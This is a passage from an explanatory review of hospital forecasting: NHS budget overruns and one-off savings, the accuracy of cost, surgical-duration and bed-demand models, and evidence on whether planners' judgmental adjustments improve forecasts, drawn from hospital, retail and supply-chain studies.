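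Yet just over half of the £5 billion saved in 2022–23 came from one-off measures, such as delaying an expense. These measures help a hospital meet this year's target but do not lower next year's costs, so the finance officer has to find the same amount again. *Month 10 financial position 2025/26* (O’Mahony, 2026) reported that 56% of providers were on plan after ten months. By the end of the year, nearly 80% of organisations had met their plans. Late one-off measures could explain part of the rise, though the two figures may cover slightly different groups. When NHS Providers surveyed leaders that March, many finance directors expected to meet a large part of their savings targets through one-off measures, including accounting adjustments. Audit Wales also found that the Welsh NHS relied too much on one-off savings.

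#### When the budget moves, or the patients do

Comparing spending with the final budget can hide a bad forecast, because governments often raise the budget during the year. *Is the era of annual NHS top-ups over?* (Harvey-Rich and Warner, 2026) compares the original and final day-to-day budgets of England's health department, excluding accounting changes and transfers between departments. The top-ups were £7.9 billion in 2023–24, £15.8 billion in 2024–25 and only £0.4 billion in 2025–26.

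Managers who expect a top-up have less reason to treat the original budget as a limit. Some finance staff told the National Audit Office that they saw top-ups as inevitable and that needing them damaged their professional credibility.

Harvey-Rich and Warner give several reasons why the budget held in 2025–26. The initial budget allowed 3.0% growth after inflation, compared with an average of 0.7% a year in the original plans for the previous two years. Productivity probably rose, though by about as much as in the year before. Hospital activity also grew more slowly. Healthcare Management's *Slower recruitment and hospital activity growth help slash NHS top-up* puts the growth in planned admissions at 0.4%, down from 9%.

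Hospitals partly control the patient volume in the cost formula. Emergency volume is mostly outside their control, but managers can slow planned operations when money runs short. Spending then matches the budget and the forecast looks accurate, while patients wait longer. A finance officer checking last year's cost forecast should therefore compare forecast and actual volumes as well as spending.

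### How accurately do models predict costs?

Most cost models in recent hospital research predict the cost of a single patient. Researchers commonly report R-squared, the share of the variation in cost between patients that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. *Development, evaluation and comparison of machine learning algorithms for predicting in-hospital patient charges* reports values of about 0.7 for patients with heart failure, chronic lung disease or a dangerous complication of diabetes. An earlier version of that study, *Development and Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting In-hospital Patient Charges*, found that ordinary linear regression did no worse than more elaborate methods.

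A figure of 0.7 overstates how useful the model is for planning. Its most important predictor was length of stay, followed by the number of procedures, and a hospital knows neither when a patient arrives. To forecast next year's costs, a finance officer would first have to forecast both, and errors in those forecasts would add to the model's own.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying cost drivers of inpatient traditional Chinese medicine* that their model's inputs include parts of the cost it estimates. They therefore present the model as a way to explain costs after they have been incurred. A finance officer offered a cost model should ask when each input becomes available.

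Models that predict future costs from a person's medical history do much worse. Spain's existing system accounts for about 31% of the variation in total health costs, according to *Nursing Process Data for Health Care Cost Prediction Using Machine Learning*. In Taiwan, *An in-depth assessment of a diagnosis-based risk adjustment model based on national health insurance claims* found that predictions of people's future spending were off by 96% to 112% on average, and that hospital spending was the hardest kind to predict.

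Some models only flag patients likely to lose the hospital money. *Prediction of financial deficits of postoperative patients in the intensive care unit* tested such models on records from 6,743 patients at Tohoku University Hospital in Japan. The best model classified 78.5% of cases correctly, but only 6.3% of the patients caused a loss, so always predicting no loss would have been correct 93.7% of the time. The model does rank patients well, giving a loss-making patient a higher risk than another patient about 86% of the time. But if it is equally accurate for patients who cause a loss and those who don't, only about one in five of the patients it flags would actually cause one. The model might help a manager decide which cases to review, but it is a poor basis for setting money aside case by case.

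A hospital's budget can still be accurate when the forecasts for single patients have large errors, because many of the errors cancel in the total. If the errors are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation equal to the average cost per patient, the total error for n patients has a standard deviation of √n times that average. The total cost is n times the average, so the relative error is 1/√n, or 1% for 10,000 patients.

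Errors that affect every patient's cost in the same direction remain in the total, however many patients there are. If nurses' pay is 3% higher than expected, so is the nursing cost of every patient-day. These errors are large in the English accounts. Each additional 1% on NHS pay costs about £1 billion, and in 2023–24 inflation in other costs added £1.4 billion more than the budget had allowed. A better model of individual patients would not have predicted either. *Artificial intelligence-assisted medical coding and DRG management*, a review of AI in hospital billing, notes that cost predictions also depend on charging standards and insurance policies, which can change.

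The surveys of English finance officers concern negotiated plans, and the modelling studies measure only accuracy. None of these studies followed a finance officer who had to accept or change a model's cost forecast, so they don't show whether finance officers make such forecasts better or worse.

### A nursing budget calculated from bed records

Managers at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam put a model's result into a budget. Elkhuizen, Bor and colleagues (2007), in *Capacity management of nursing staff as a vehicle for organizational improvement*, built the model, which calculates how many nurses a ward needs for each shift and for the year. At the time, many Dutch hospitals carried forward past staffing levels.

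The model used by Elkhuizen and colleagues starts from hourly records of occupied beds and takes the highest number in each shift. For each type of shift, it finds the number of beds that is enough 95% of the time, then divides it by the number of patients per nurse agreed by management and the ward to get the number of nurses needed. Elkhuizen and colleagues chose 95% because it matched current practice. By the newsvendor rule, that level implies that a shortage is 19 times as costly as a surplus.

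The infants' ward, for example, had 16 beds and a ratio of 3.5 patients per nurse, so it needed five nurses on a weekday morning. All the shifts together came to 34,375 nursing hours a year. A full-time nurse works about 1,522 hours a year after holidays, training and sick leave, so the ward needed 22.6 full-time posts, compared with the 26.7 it had.

The team tested the model by taking one ward's 2005 records and adding the growth in admissions and length of stay that occurred in 2006. The result, 27.0 posts, matched a calculation from the 2006 records. The match confirms the arithmetic, but a planner working in 2005 would have had to forecast the growth.

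With the model, wards and management could argue about something more specific than whether a ward had enough nurses. Cardiology nurses felt overworked, yet by the ward's own ratios it had 3.4 posts too many. The discussion turned to the ratios, which seemed to give each nurse too many patients for a cardiology ward. With fewer patients per nurse, the ward needed 29.8 posts and had only 25.8. They then considered shortening the average stay of 12 days. A stay two days shorter would reduce the need to 25.1 posts, and the ward could help by preparing for discharge earlier. This would work only if the department left the freed beds empty, and it had no plans to admit more patients.

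The question was whether to merge two small internal medicine wards. Merged, they would need 3.2 fewer posts, partly because ups and downs in patient numbers even out on a larger ward. The estimated saving was €144,000 a year.

The model calculated a combined surplus of 5.1 posts across the five children's wards, worth more than €200,000 a year, although the teenagers' ward was 2.1 posts short. Management had observers spend several weeks on two wards that were not meeting their agreed ratios, rather than telling the overstaffed wards to cut nurses. The observers traced most of the inefficiency to doctors' disorganised rounds and uncertainty about when patients would arrive and leave, which nurses could not fix alone.

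The hospital then adopted the calculated staffing in its 2007 budget and removed the unexplained differences between the children's wards. The infants' ward was budgeted 22.6 posts, which would be enough only if it reached a target ratio it had not been meeting. Elkhuizen and colleagues, who were assessing their own model, give no figures for the wards' actual spending in 2007.

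## Are the models more accurate than the people who plan?

Models have usually predicted operating times more accurately than surgeons or schedulers, though sometimes by only a few minutes. There is less evidence on beds. In Vancouver, a model appeared to do far better than hospital staff, but the staff were choosing a safe number of beds rather than predicting how many patients would come.

### Surgeons' estimates of operating time

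Operating room managers schedule each day's operations using estimates of how long each will take, which often come from the surgeon. In *Optimizing surgical efficiency*, Kwong, Noorchenarboo and colleagues (2025) compared such estimates with predictions from several models for 17,246 planned general surgery procedures at three academic hospitals. They measured the time from when the patient entered the operating room to when the patient left. The best model was a neural network, a program that learns a complex formula from past cases.

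Kwong and colleagues conclude that the network was more accurate by over 18 minutes. That figure is the difference in bias, which is the average miss when direction counts. The surgeons' estimates were 18.5 minutes too short on average, while the network's were almost exactly right on average. A summary on a co-author's website, *Can AI Predict How Long a Surgery Will Take* (2025), also gives the size of the misses regardless of direction, and there the gap is much smaller:

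| Measure | Neural network | Linear regression | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 31.8 minutes | 36.9 minutes | 35.3 minutes |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 26% | 31% | 34% |
| Bias | 0.4 minutes too short | About 2 minutes too short | 18.5 minutes too short |
| R-squared | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The network's typical error was 3.5 minutes (10%) smaller than the surgeons'. Linear regression had a larger mean absolute error than the surgeons. The surgeons' estimates had the same R-squared as the network's, so they seem to have captured the differences between operations about as well. The surgeons underestimated by 18.5 minutes on average, and adding that to each of their estimates would remove the bias and might close much of the gap with the network.

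In *More accurate, unbiased predictions of operating room times increase labor productivity*, Wang and Dexter (2022) point out that correcting a bias takes only arithmetic. They recommend that researchers make sure existing estimates have little bias before crediting machine learning with an improvement.

Surgeons may have reasons to book less time than they expect to need. *Identification of systematic underestimation (bias) of case durations during case scheduling* (Dexter, Macario and Ledolter, 2007) covers 66,561 operations at a university hospital, where estimates fell short by 22 minutes for every eight hours of operating room time used. The shortfall arose because surgeons and schedulers booked slightly too little time for many operations to fit them into the staffed hours, not because a few estimates were far too low. A booked time is therefore partly a forecast and partly a request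 for a place on the list, and a surgeon who books 100 minutes may privately expect 110.

Models have also been more accurate than people in other specialties, but not in every case. *Development and validation of machine learning models to improve prediction* reports that models of cataract surgery were 20% more accurate than surgeons, with most errors under five minutes. *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management*, a review, describes a US study by Bartek and colleagues of 14,345 operations. Their models tailored to each surgeon raised the share of operations predicted to within 10% from 32% to 39%, but only 45% of all the models they built were at least as accurate as the schedulers.

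### Models in live use

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence than a test on old records, because the hospital has to plan its day using the model's predictions. *Effect of a predictive model on planned surgical duration accuracy* (Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York in the spring of 2018. The researchers randomly assigned 683 patients having bowel or gynaecological surgery to have the length of their operation estimated in the usual way or predicted by a model the day before.

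| Outcome | Usual estimate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 59.3 minutes | 49.5 minutes |
| Patient's wait caused by a late start | 49.4 minutes | 16.3 minutes |
| Time between one operation and the next | 70.6 minutes | 69.1 minutes |

Patients waited 33 minutes less, although the average forecast error fell by only about 10 minutes. This is probably because patients wait when the operation before theirs overruns, and the model reduced underestimates. Surgeons did not wait longer between operations.

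Critics argued in a letter to the journal that correcting the schedulers' bias would have achieved the same result. Strömblad and Wilson (2021) responded in *Simply adjusting for schedulers' bias in estimated case durations*. The trial had no group with bias-corrected estimates, so it cannot show whether the critics were right. It does show that patients waited less when the hospital replaced its usual estimates with the model's.

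The New York model used more than 300 variables, some of which became available only shortly before surgery, but schedulers often need an estimate months earlier. *Development, deployment, and implementation of a machine learning surgical case length prediction* (Zaribafzadeh, Webster and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built for Duke University Health System in North Carolina that uses only what the hospital knows when it books the operation. Before the model, the schedulers' estimates were within 20% of the actual time for 44% of operations, and were too short 2.6 times as often as too long. On records from early 2022, the model's estimates were within 20% for 58.7% of operations.

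In August 2022, Duke told its schedulers to use the model's estimate of how long each operation would take, but let them change it. Over the next five months and 33,815 operations, the model's estimates were within 20% of the actual time more often than the schedulers' final figures, by 5.9 percentage points. The model's estimates were too short less often, by 11.2 points, but too long more often, by 5.3 points.

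These figures understate the model's advantage over unaided schedulers, because many of the schedulers were already copying its estimates. The share of schedulers' estimates within 20% rose by 3.4 percentage points compared with early 2022. Part of that gain may have come from better records, since Duke also asked surgeons' teams to enter procedure codes more carefully.

The model seems to have done worse in live use than in testing. If the schedulers started from about 44%, they reached about 47% and the model reached about 53%. The model had reached 58.7% on the old records. The live figures come from selected Duke sites, which could explain some of the drop.

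### When the rival is an average

Many studies compare a model with software or a historical average instead of a person. Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues (2026) tested their model on 8,728 operations at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania in *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model*. The model's mean absolute error was 39.6 minutes. The estimate from the hospital's records system, based mainly on averages of past cases, had an error of 51.8 minutes.

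Much of that advantage came from unusual operations. Where the hospital had enough similar past cases, the model came within 30 minutes for 59% of operations and the built-in estimate for 56%. Where it didn't have enough, the figures were 35% and 29%, and the model's average error was 35 minutes smaller than the built-in estimate's.

Surgeons might predict the length of unusual operations better than models do. *Dive into the difficulties of predicting case durations when "doubletons" are included* (Paone, 2026) reports on research by Dexter, Fahy and Epstein into outpatient surgery centres. They found machine learning suitable for common procedures, but say that methods using the surgeon's or scheduler's estimate often perform well for uncommon ones. A model has few examples of a rare operation to learn from, but a surgeon can think through the steps.

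Comparing models with historical averages is still useful to a hospital that schedules by those averages. *Machine learning models to predict surgical case duration*, a review, lists several comparisons in which the model was more accurate, though in some the difference was small. In *A statistical model-driven surgical case scheduling system* (2019), a randomised trial at one hospital, scheduling with a statistical model instead of historical averages improved several measures of efficiency and staff satisfaction. But a hospital whose schedulers already correct the averages by hand should expect a smaller gain.

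### Beds on the COVID-19 wards in Vancouver

Johnson, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting ward-level bed requirements to aid pandemic resource planning*, tested forecasts at two Vancouver hospitals during the pandemic. They could compare the forecasts with staff decisions only at the smaller hospital, St. Paul's, which has 446 beds. St. Paul's kept patients with confirmed and suspected COVID-19 on separate wards, and staff resized these wards by moving temporary walls and reassigning nurses.

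From September 2020 to June 2021, the average difference between the number of beds staff set aside and the number occupied was 9.8. For the upper limit of a statistical model's 95% prediction interval, calculated one day ahead, the average difference was 5.0. Johnson and colleagues conclude that planning to this upper limit would have been about twice as accurate as the staff's decisions.

The comparison treats a spare bed as being as bad as a missing one. By that measure, the safer a plan is, the worse it looks:

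| Number of beds planned | Average distance from beds occupied | Expected share of days with too few beds |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 1.6 | 50% |
| Upper end of 80% interval | 3.2 | 10% |
| Upper end of 90% interval | 4.1 | 5% |
| Upper end of 95% interval | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| Upper end of 99% interval | 7.0 | 0.5% |
| Capacity set by staff | 9.8 | Not reported |

The last column assumes that the intervals are accurate and that misses are equally likely in either direction. The point forecast comes closest to the number of beds occupied, but no bed manager would choose it for patients with an infectious disease.

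Staff could have come much closer if they had been trying to predict the next day's patient count. Using the current day's count as the forecast would have missed by about 1.8 beds, so the 9.8-bed gap mostly reflects how much spare capacity staff kept.

The staff at St. Paul's may still have kept too large a buffer. On average, the number of beds they planned for was further from the number occupied than the upper 99% limit was, and demand should exceed that limit on only one day in 200. But following a limit calculated one day ahead would mean resizing the wards every day, while the staff resized them about every five days, so a limit calculated further ahead would be a fairer comparison. In ten especially volatile weeks, the upper limit calculated seven days ahead differed from the number of beds occupied by 5.2 on average, and the actual number fell outside the interval in one week. A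 smaller buffer might have been enough most of the time, although a limit calculated five days ahead would have been too low during a surge in January 2021.

Johnson and colleagues also tested the models on past data. Each forecast used only earlier patient counts, but the team used the test months to choose the best model and which outside data to include. This probably made little difference at St. Paul's, where a version without outside data did almost as well. A larger problem is that nobody used these forecasts to run a ward.

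To show that planners held too many beds, a study would have to compare plans that ran short equally often and count the spare beds in each. Johnson and colleagues let hospital staff decide how many spare beds to keep. Their online tool estimates the chance that demand will exceed a planned capacity. In one example with 18 beds, the chance was 3% for the next day and 19% for the fourth day.

### Longer horizons and smaller hospitals

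A model's advantage also depends on how far ahead a planner needs the number. Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems*, predicted how many patients would leave between noon and 4 p.m. at two hospitals in the US Midwest:

| Hospital | Average miss, forecast at noon | Average miss, forecast at 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
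| 505 beds | 11% | 16% |
| 56 beds | 24% | 35% |

Forecasting four hours ahead increased the percentage error by nearly half at both hospitals. The smaller hospital's percentage error was more than twice the larger one's, although its forecasts were off by fewer patients. In a related test, the model's forecasts of discharges over the next four hours were off by 1.4 patients at the smaller hospital and 2.8 at the larger one.

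Relative error was larger at the small hospital because it discharged fewer patients. It discharged 5.7 in an average four-hour period, while the large hospital discharged 20.8, or 3.7 times as many. If relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, as it did in the budget example, it should be about 1.9 times as large at the small hospital. The actual ratio was also about 1.9. Relative error should also grow when a planner splits a hospital forecast into ward forecasts, because each ward has fewer patients.

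The model is least accurate, in relative terms, where a person can most easily know every patient. A charge nurse expecting six discharges may know which patient has no lift home until evening. Acosta-Perez and colleagues did not ask charge nurses for their own predictions, so their study cannot show whether the nurses or the model would have been more accurate.

A forecast made further ahead can have a smaller error if the quantity is easier to predict. Vural and colleagues' forecast of the next day's average waiting-room count had an error of 2.0 people, compared with 4.2 for their six-hour forecast. Busy and quiet hours cancel out in a daily average, so it varies about half as much as the hourly count. Relative to that variation, the two forecasts were about equally accurate. A manager deciding whether to open hallway spaces at 8 p.m. needs the six-hour forecast, which was least accurate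 at that hour, with an average error of 5.5 people. Vural and colleagues did not test the patient flow team's own predictions.

Season matters as well. An older study, Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the Requirement for Nonelective Hospital Beds in the National Health Service*, covered 121 English hospital trusts. It compared automated models with the method that an NHS agency had recommended before 2020, which predicts the number of beds occupied by emergency patients from the average for the same weekday over the past six weeks. For a trust with 500 beds, the typical errors work out as follows:

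| Period | Official method | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks in summer 2016 | 13 beds | 12 beds |
| Four weeks in winter 2017 | 43 beds | 25 beds |

Only one of the three models beat the official method in summer, but all three did in winter, probably because the official method's six-week average reacts slowly when demand is changing. The best winter model gives more weight to recent days. Even so, its error grew from 11 beds in the first week to 47 in the fourth, so it was little help in deciding how many planned operations a trust could safely book a month ahead. Shah and colleagues tested one summer and one winter, and the comparison was again with a formula, which a bed manager who knew that flu was spreading might have corrected.

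### What accuracy leaves open

A planner who is less accurate than a model on average can still improve on it on certain days. Suppose a census model misses by an average of 3.4 patients on ordinary days and a bed manager misses by 6. On one day in 20, something happens that the model has no data on, such as a burst pipe that closes a ward, and the model misses by 15 and the manager by 5. Over all days, the model's average miss is 4.0 and the manager's is about 6. A hospital that used the manager's forecast on the unusual days and the model's on the rest would have an average miss of 3.5.

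That gain depends on the manager recognising which days are unusual. Duke's model takes the surgeon's estimate as one of its inputs, and its developers asked surgeons to supply one especially for new or complicated operations.

But more information does not always produce a better estimate. In *Accuracy of operative time prediction in endometriosis surgery*, a randomised trial, the group with the most information before surgery had the smallest share of accurate time estimates, 19 to 23 percentage points below the groups with only one piece of information. However, the trial was too small to rule out chance.

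A more accurate model may not change a hospital's decisions. Wang and Dexter simulated operating rooms and found that smaller prediction errors had a negligible effect on productivity when managers kept the number of hours available for scheduling the same. Productivity rose by about 6% when managers used the better predictions to fill 11.5 hours of a 12-hour staff shift instead of 10.5, while keeping the risk of working late below 10%. At Duke, the share of available operating room time in use hardly changed after the hospital introduced the model, although a nursing shortage that year makes the comparison hard to interpret.

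Shah and colleagues expected a similar obstacle in the NHS. Managers there can seldom cut staff at short notice, and a shortage would do more harm than a surplus. The researchers therefore thought that managers would act more readily on forecasts of high demand than of low demand, and that routine forecasting would probably raise costs at first.

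## Do planners' adjustments improve a forecast?

Most of the evidence comes from retail and supply chains, where planners' adjustments have often made forecasts somewhat more accurate on average, and large adjustments have helped more than small ones. The closest hospital evidence is on operating times, where adjustments made forecasts less accurate.

### Measuring what an adjustment adds

Forecast value added measures how much a step in the forecasting process reduces forecast error. For a planner's adjustments, it is the model's mean absolute error minus the adjusted forecast's mean absolute error over the same days. In the invented log below, a model predicts a census of 104 every day and a bed manager adjusts the prediction each morning.

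| Day | Actual | Model | Adjusted | Model's miss | Adjusted miss | Gain | Manager's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 | 108 | 4 | 8 | −4 | Feels busy |
| 2 | 110 | 104 | 106 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Looks low |
| 3 | 95 | 104 | 100 | 9 | 5 | 4 | Looks high |
| 4 | 120 | 104 | 118 | 16 | 2 | 14 | Nearby emergency department closed |
| 5 | 105 | 104 | 110 | 1 | 5 | −4 | Yesterday was busy |

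The model's mean absolute error is 36/5 = 7.2 patients, and the adjusted forecast's is 24/5 = 4.8. The forecast value added is 2.4 patients a day.

All of the improvement came from the adjustment on day four. The other four adjustments together increased the total error by two patients, so the manager would have done better to leave the forecast alone on those days.

An adjustment reduces a forecast's error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of that error. On day one, the manager raised a forecast that was already too high. On day five, the manager adjusted in the right direction but added six patients to a forecast that was only one too low.

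Five days are far too few to judge whether a planner's adjustments help. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, warns against comparing forecasting methods on small samples. With daily gains this uneven, an average gain of 2.4 would take about 38 days to reach twice its standard error, a common test of whether a result is more than chance. Even that figure assumes that each day is independent of the last, but daily census counts aren't independent, because many of Monday's patients are still in the hospital on Tuesday.

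### Why log both numbers and the reason?

If a manager changes a forecast from 104 to 118 and the software keeps only the 118, nobody can later work out what the manager contributed. The log should keep both numbers. It should also include the days when the manager changed nothing, because choosing when to leave a forecast alone is part of the skill.

Planners' recorded reasons show which adjustments relied on information the model didn't have. After a few months, the hospital might find that adjustments labelled "nearby emergency department closed" reduced the forecast error by ten patients each time, while those labelled "feels busy" didn't reduce it at all. Analysts could then add closures to the model.

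A written reason can also show that an adjusted number is no longer a forecast. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) describe a British retailer where upward adjustments by staff raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. The staff were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out. They still called the result a forecast, so other managers could have mistaken it for expected sales. A nurse manager who raises a forecast from 104 to 112 "to be safe" is likewise adding a safety margin, so forecast value added is the wrong measure of that change.

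Companies seem to overrate their record-keeping. Fildes and Goodwin report that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

*Humans-in-the-loop forecasting*, by Olavson, describes how Google plans computing capacity. The people responsible for the costs of forecasting too low and those responsible for the costs of forecasting too high must both understand and approve any gap between the statistical forecast and the agreed one. Sometimes they accept the gap because it reflects known future changes, and sometimes analysts correct the model instead. In a hospital, this would mean that a nurse manager and a finance officer both approve a large adjustment.

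### Size and direction

The best-known field study is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which covers more than 60,000 forecasts at three manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) and one retailer. At each company, software produced a forecast for every product, and staff could change it to account for promotions, customers' plans or the weather. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at the three manufacturers. Relatively large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse.

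An earlier working paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives figures for the manufacturers:

| Direction | Number of adjustments | Median error, before and after | Mean error, before and after | Moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 20.2%, 17.6% | 29.1%, 39.6% | 34% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 20.7%, 15.7% | 46.9%, 26.6% | 28% |

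Downward adjustments reduced both the median and the mean error. Upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the mean, which suggests that a minority of them were badly wrong. Fildes and colleagues blame optimism among staff, who hoped that promotions would raise sales more than they did.

Larger adjustments were more likely to go in the right direction. Among upward adjustments, 55% of the smaller half did so, barely better than chance, compared with 74% of the larger half. For downward adjustments, the shares were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that making a large change takes courage, so people do it only when they have good information. They suspect that people make many of the small changes to show that they are doing their job. The drug company spent about 80 hours of managers' time a month on forecast review meetings.

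Banning upward adjustments would have raised the manufacturers' improvement in average error from 3.6 percentage points to about 9, averaged over all adjusted forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin give a figure of more than 20 points, which overstates the benefit because it covers only the forecasts that were adjusted downward.

A weak model can also make adjustments look valuable. At the retailer, using the previous week's sales as the forecast was more accurate than using the software. A hospital should check its model against a simple forecast, such as the weekday average, before crediting a planner with improving on the model.

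A larger reanalysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and was less favourable to adjustments. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half the products. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, and large downward ones helped most. The reanalysis found little evidence that people made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to react instead to cues that had little or no bearing on demand.

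### Experiments with adjustments

Records of forecasts and sales can show whether an adjustment was accurate, but not how it affected profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports an experiment that measured the effect on profit at a US car parts chain, where an algorithm set stock levels from a forecast. For one group of parts, the algorithm used the forecast unchanged. For the other, the chain's merchants could adjust the forecast first. Allowing adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average.

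The experiment covered 17,476 parts and 24 merchants. According to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, about two-thirds of the gain from merchants' adjustments came from the tenth of parts that had earned the most the year before, and nearly all of it came from the top fifth. In three of the lower-earning tenths, adjustments reduced profit. Yet among established parts, merchants changed forecasts almost as often for the lower-earning half (79%) as for the upper half (82%).

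Merchants also helped most where the model had little history to learn from. For parts with growing sales, the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 61% lower when merchants could adjust the forecast. For established parts, the error was practically the same whether or not they could adjust it.

The appendix works out how strong a planner's information has to be. If e is the model's error and a is the adjustment, the adjusted forecast's error is e + a, and its square is

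(e + a)² = e² + 2ea + a².

The term a² is never negative, so adjusting a forecast always introduces some error. The average squared error falls only if the adjustments offset the model's errors strongly enough for 2ea to outweigh a². In the experiment, a² averaged about 2,361 and 2ea about −4,130, leaving aside any constant bias, so the merchants cut the squared error by about 1,768. They changed the average forecast by only 0.32 units, so they were doing more than correcting a bias that simple arithmetic could have removed. A planner with real private information can still make a forecast worse by overreacting to it, because a² can then outweigh 2ea.

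An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer had the opposite result. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* found that merchants reduced profit by 5.77%, although they raised it for products with growing sales. These merchants overrode the software's decisions, whereas those in the later experiment adjusted the forecast and left the stock calculation to the algorithm. That may explain the difference in results, but neither experiment compared the two kinds of change.

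Laboratory evidence makes the explanation more plausible. Flicker (2025), in *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms*, starts from the idea that managers often know something useful about demand but struggle to turn it into the right order. In Flicker's method, the manager gives only a point forecast. An algorithm uses that manager's past forecasts to estimate a range of likely demand, then calculates the order. In eight experiments, the resulting orders were better than those made by people alone or by algorithms alone. The method worked equally well when people's private information came as images, colours or tones, which are hard to enter into a model. A hospital could try something similar only if it had kept its planners' past forecasts.

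#### How far ahead can people help?

In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (2023), Revilla, Saenz and colleagues studied a consumer goods company that supplies a large online retailer in China. They randomly assigned each of 1,888 products to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks. A machine-learning system made the forecast alone in the first, people could step in at the main stages in the second, and they could step in at every stage in the third. The company's 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience, and they could ask colleagues about promotions, stock and marketing plans.

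People improved forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. Revilla and colleagues argue that people mistake random movements for signals at short horizons, and that a model can learn about a new product from similar products faster than a person can.

This seems to conflict with the car-parts experiments, in which people helped most with growing products that had little history. The difference may come from the models, since the Chinese system could use the retailer's own indications of demand. Revilla and colleagues also analysed only the results for the last week, in April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting trade, so their finding may not hold in an ordinary week.

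Olavson reaches a similar view of horizons by considering when review is worth people's time. When a company updates a forecast every day, people have no time to review it, and little depends on each update. A forecast used to decide where Google builds data centres years ahead justifies many hours of discussion. Google once tried to take people out of its forecasts for new servers, but dropped the plan because the statistical forecasts were so uncertain that it would have had to triple its spare stock.

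### When a less accurate forecast leads to a better result

In the later car-parts experiment, merchants improved accuracy by about the same amount for parts from large and small suppliers, but they raised profit more on parts from large suppliers.

The same can happen with beds. Suppose a second bed manager, working in the same five days as the first, hears that a nearby emergency department will close for one day, on day three, four or five, but cannot find out which. This manager leaves the forecast at 104 for the first two days and raises it to 118 for the other three. The hospital opens exactly the forecast number of beds, and a missing bed costs four times as much as a spare one.

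| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Spare beds over five days | Missing beds over five days | Total cost, in spare beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7.2 | 13 | 23 | 105 |
| First manager | 4.8 | 18 | 6 | 42 |
| Second manager | 9.6 | 40 | 8 | 72 |

The second manager's forecast value added is −2.4 patients a day, compared with +2.4 for the first manager. But the second manager's adjustments cut the total cost by almost a third, because they prevented most of the shortage on day four. They would be worth making whenever a missing bed costs more than 1.8 times as much as a spare one.

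Judging the second manager by average error alone would discourage a useful warning. Counting spare beds and missing beds separately would be better. The manager could also report a one-in-three chance of a surge on each of the three days and leave the point forecast closer to the most likely outcome.

### What carries over to hospitals?

The closest hospital equivalent is at Duke, where schedulers could change the model's estimates of operating time. Their final estimates were less accurate than the model's. Since they left many estimates unchanged, the gap in accuracy must have been wider for the ones they changed.

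No published study seems to have recorded both a model's forecast and a planner's adjusted version for beds, nurse numbers or hospital budgets. The Vancouver comparison of ward capacity does not fill this gap, because staff were not adjusting the model's forecasts. Hospitals could collect the data with little extra effort. Indiana University Health's nurse-staffing software, for example, already logs its inputs and outputs.

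Until they do, the finding on the size of adjustments is probably the safest to apply to hospitals. A planner who changes a forecast by two patients without a particular reason is unlikely to have information that the model didn't use, and the same is true of a small, unexplained change to a forecast of shampoo sales.

The finding on direction is less likely to apply to hospitals. Sales staff hope for high demand, which pushes their forecasts up. A surgeon's scheduler who wants to fit in one more operation has reason to shorten a time estimate, and at Duke the schedulers' final estimates were too short more often than the model's. A finance officer under pressure to break even may also hope for fewer patients, while a nurse manager who fears a shortage may overestimate how many will come. A hospital should check adjustments most carefully when their direction suits the person making them.

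Revilla and colleagues' finding on short horizons may reverse on a ward. A charge nurse knows most of the patients who might leave that afternoon, whereas a forecaster at a consumer goods company knows little about individual shoppers.

Profit is a poor guide to hospital decisions, because a shortage of nurses may harm a patient, while a shop that runs out of a part loses a sale. The risk of harm makes it easier to justify raising a forecast as a precaution. But a hospital may have only a fixed pool of nurses to share between wards, whereas a merchant can usually order more stock. If every ward manager raises their forecast by 10%, no ward gains a nurse, and if only one does, that ward may take a nurse from a ward with greater need.

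Hospitals also take a long time to learn whether some of their adjustments help. A bed manager gets a result every day, but a finance officer who adjusts an annual forecast gets only one a year. At the rate in the five-day log, the finance officer would need 38 years to collect 38 results. Comparing many wards in the same year would help, although a pay rise or a bad winter affects them all at once.

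A hospital can also change the outcome it is trying to predict. Suppose that on day four the first manager's forecast of 118 leads the hospital to postpone six operations, and the census reaches 114 instead of 120. The logged errors are then 4 patients for the manager and 10 for the model, so the adjustment's gain falls from 14 patients to 6, although the manager's warning was just as good. To judge the warning fairly, the hospital has to record the six postponed operations next to the forecast.

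## Why do hospitals depart from what a model recommends?

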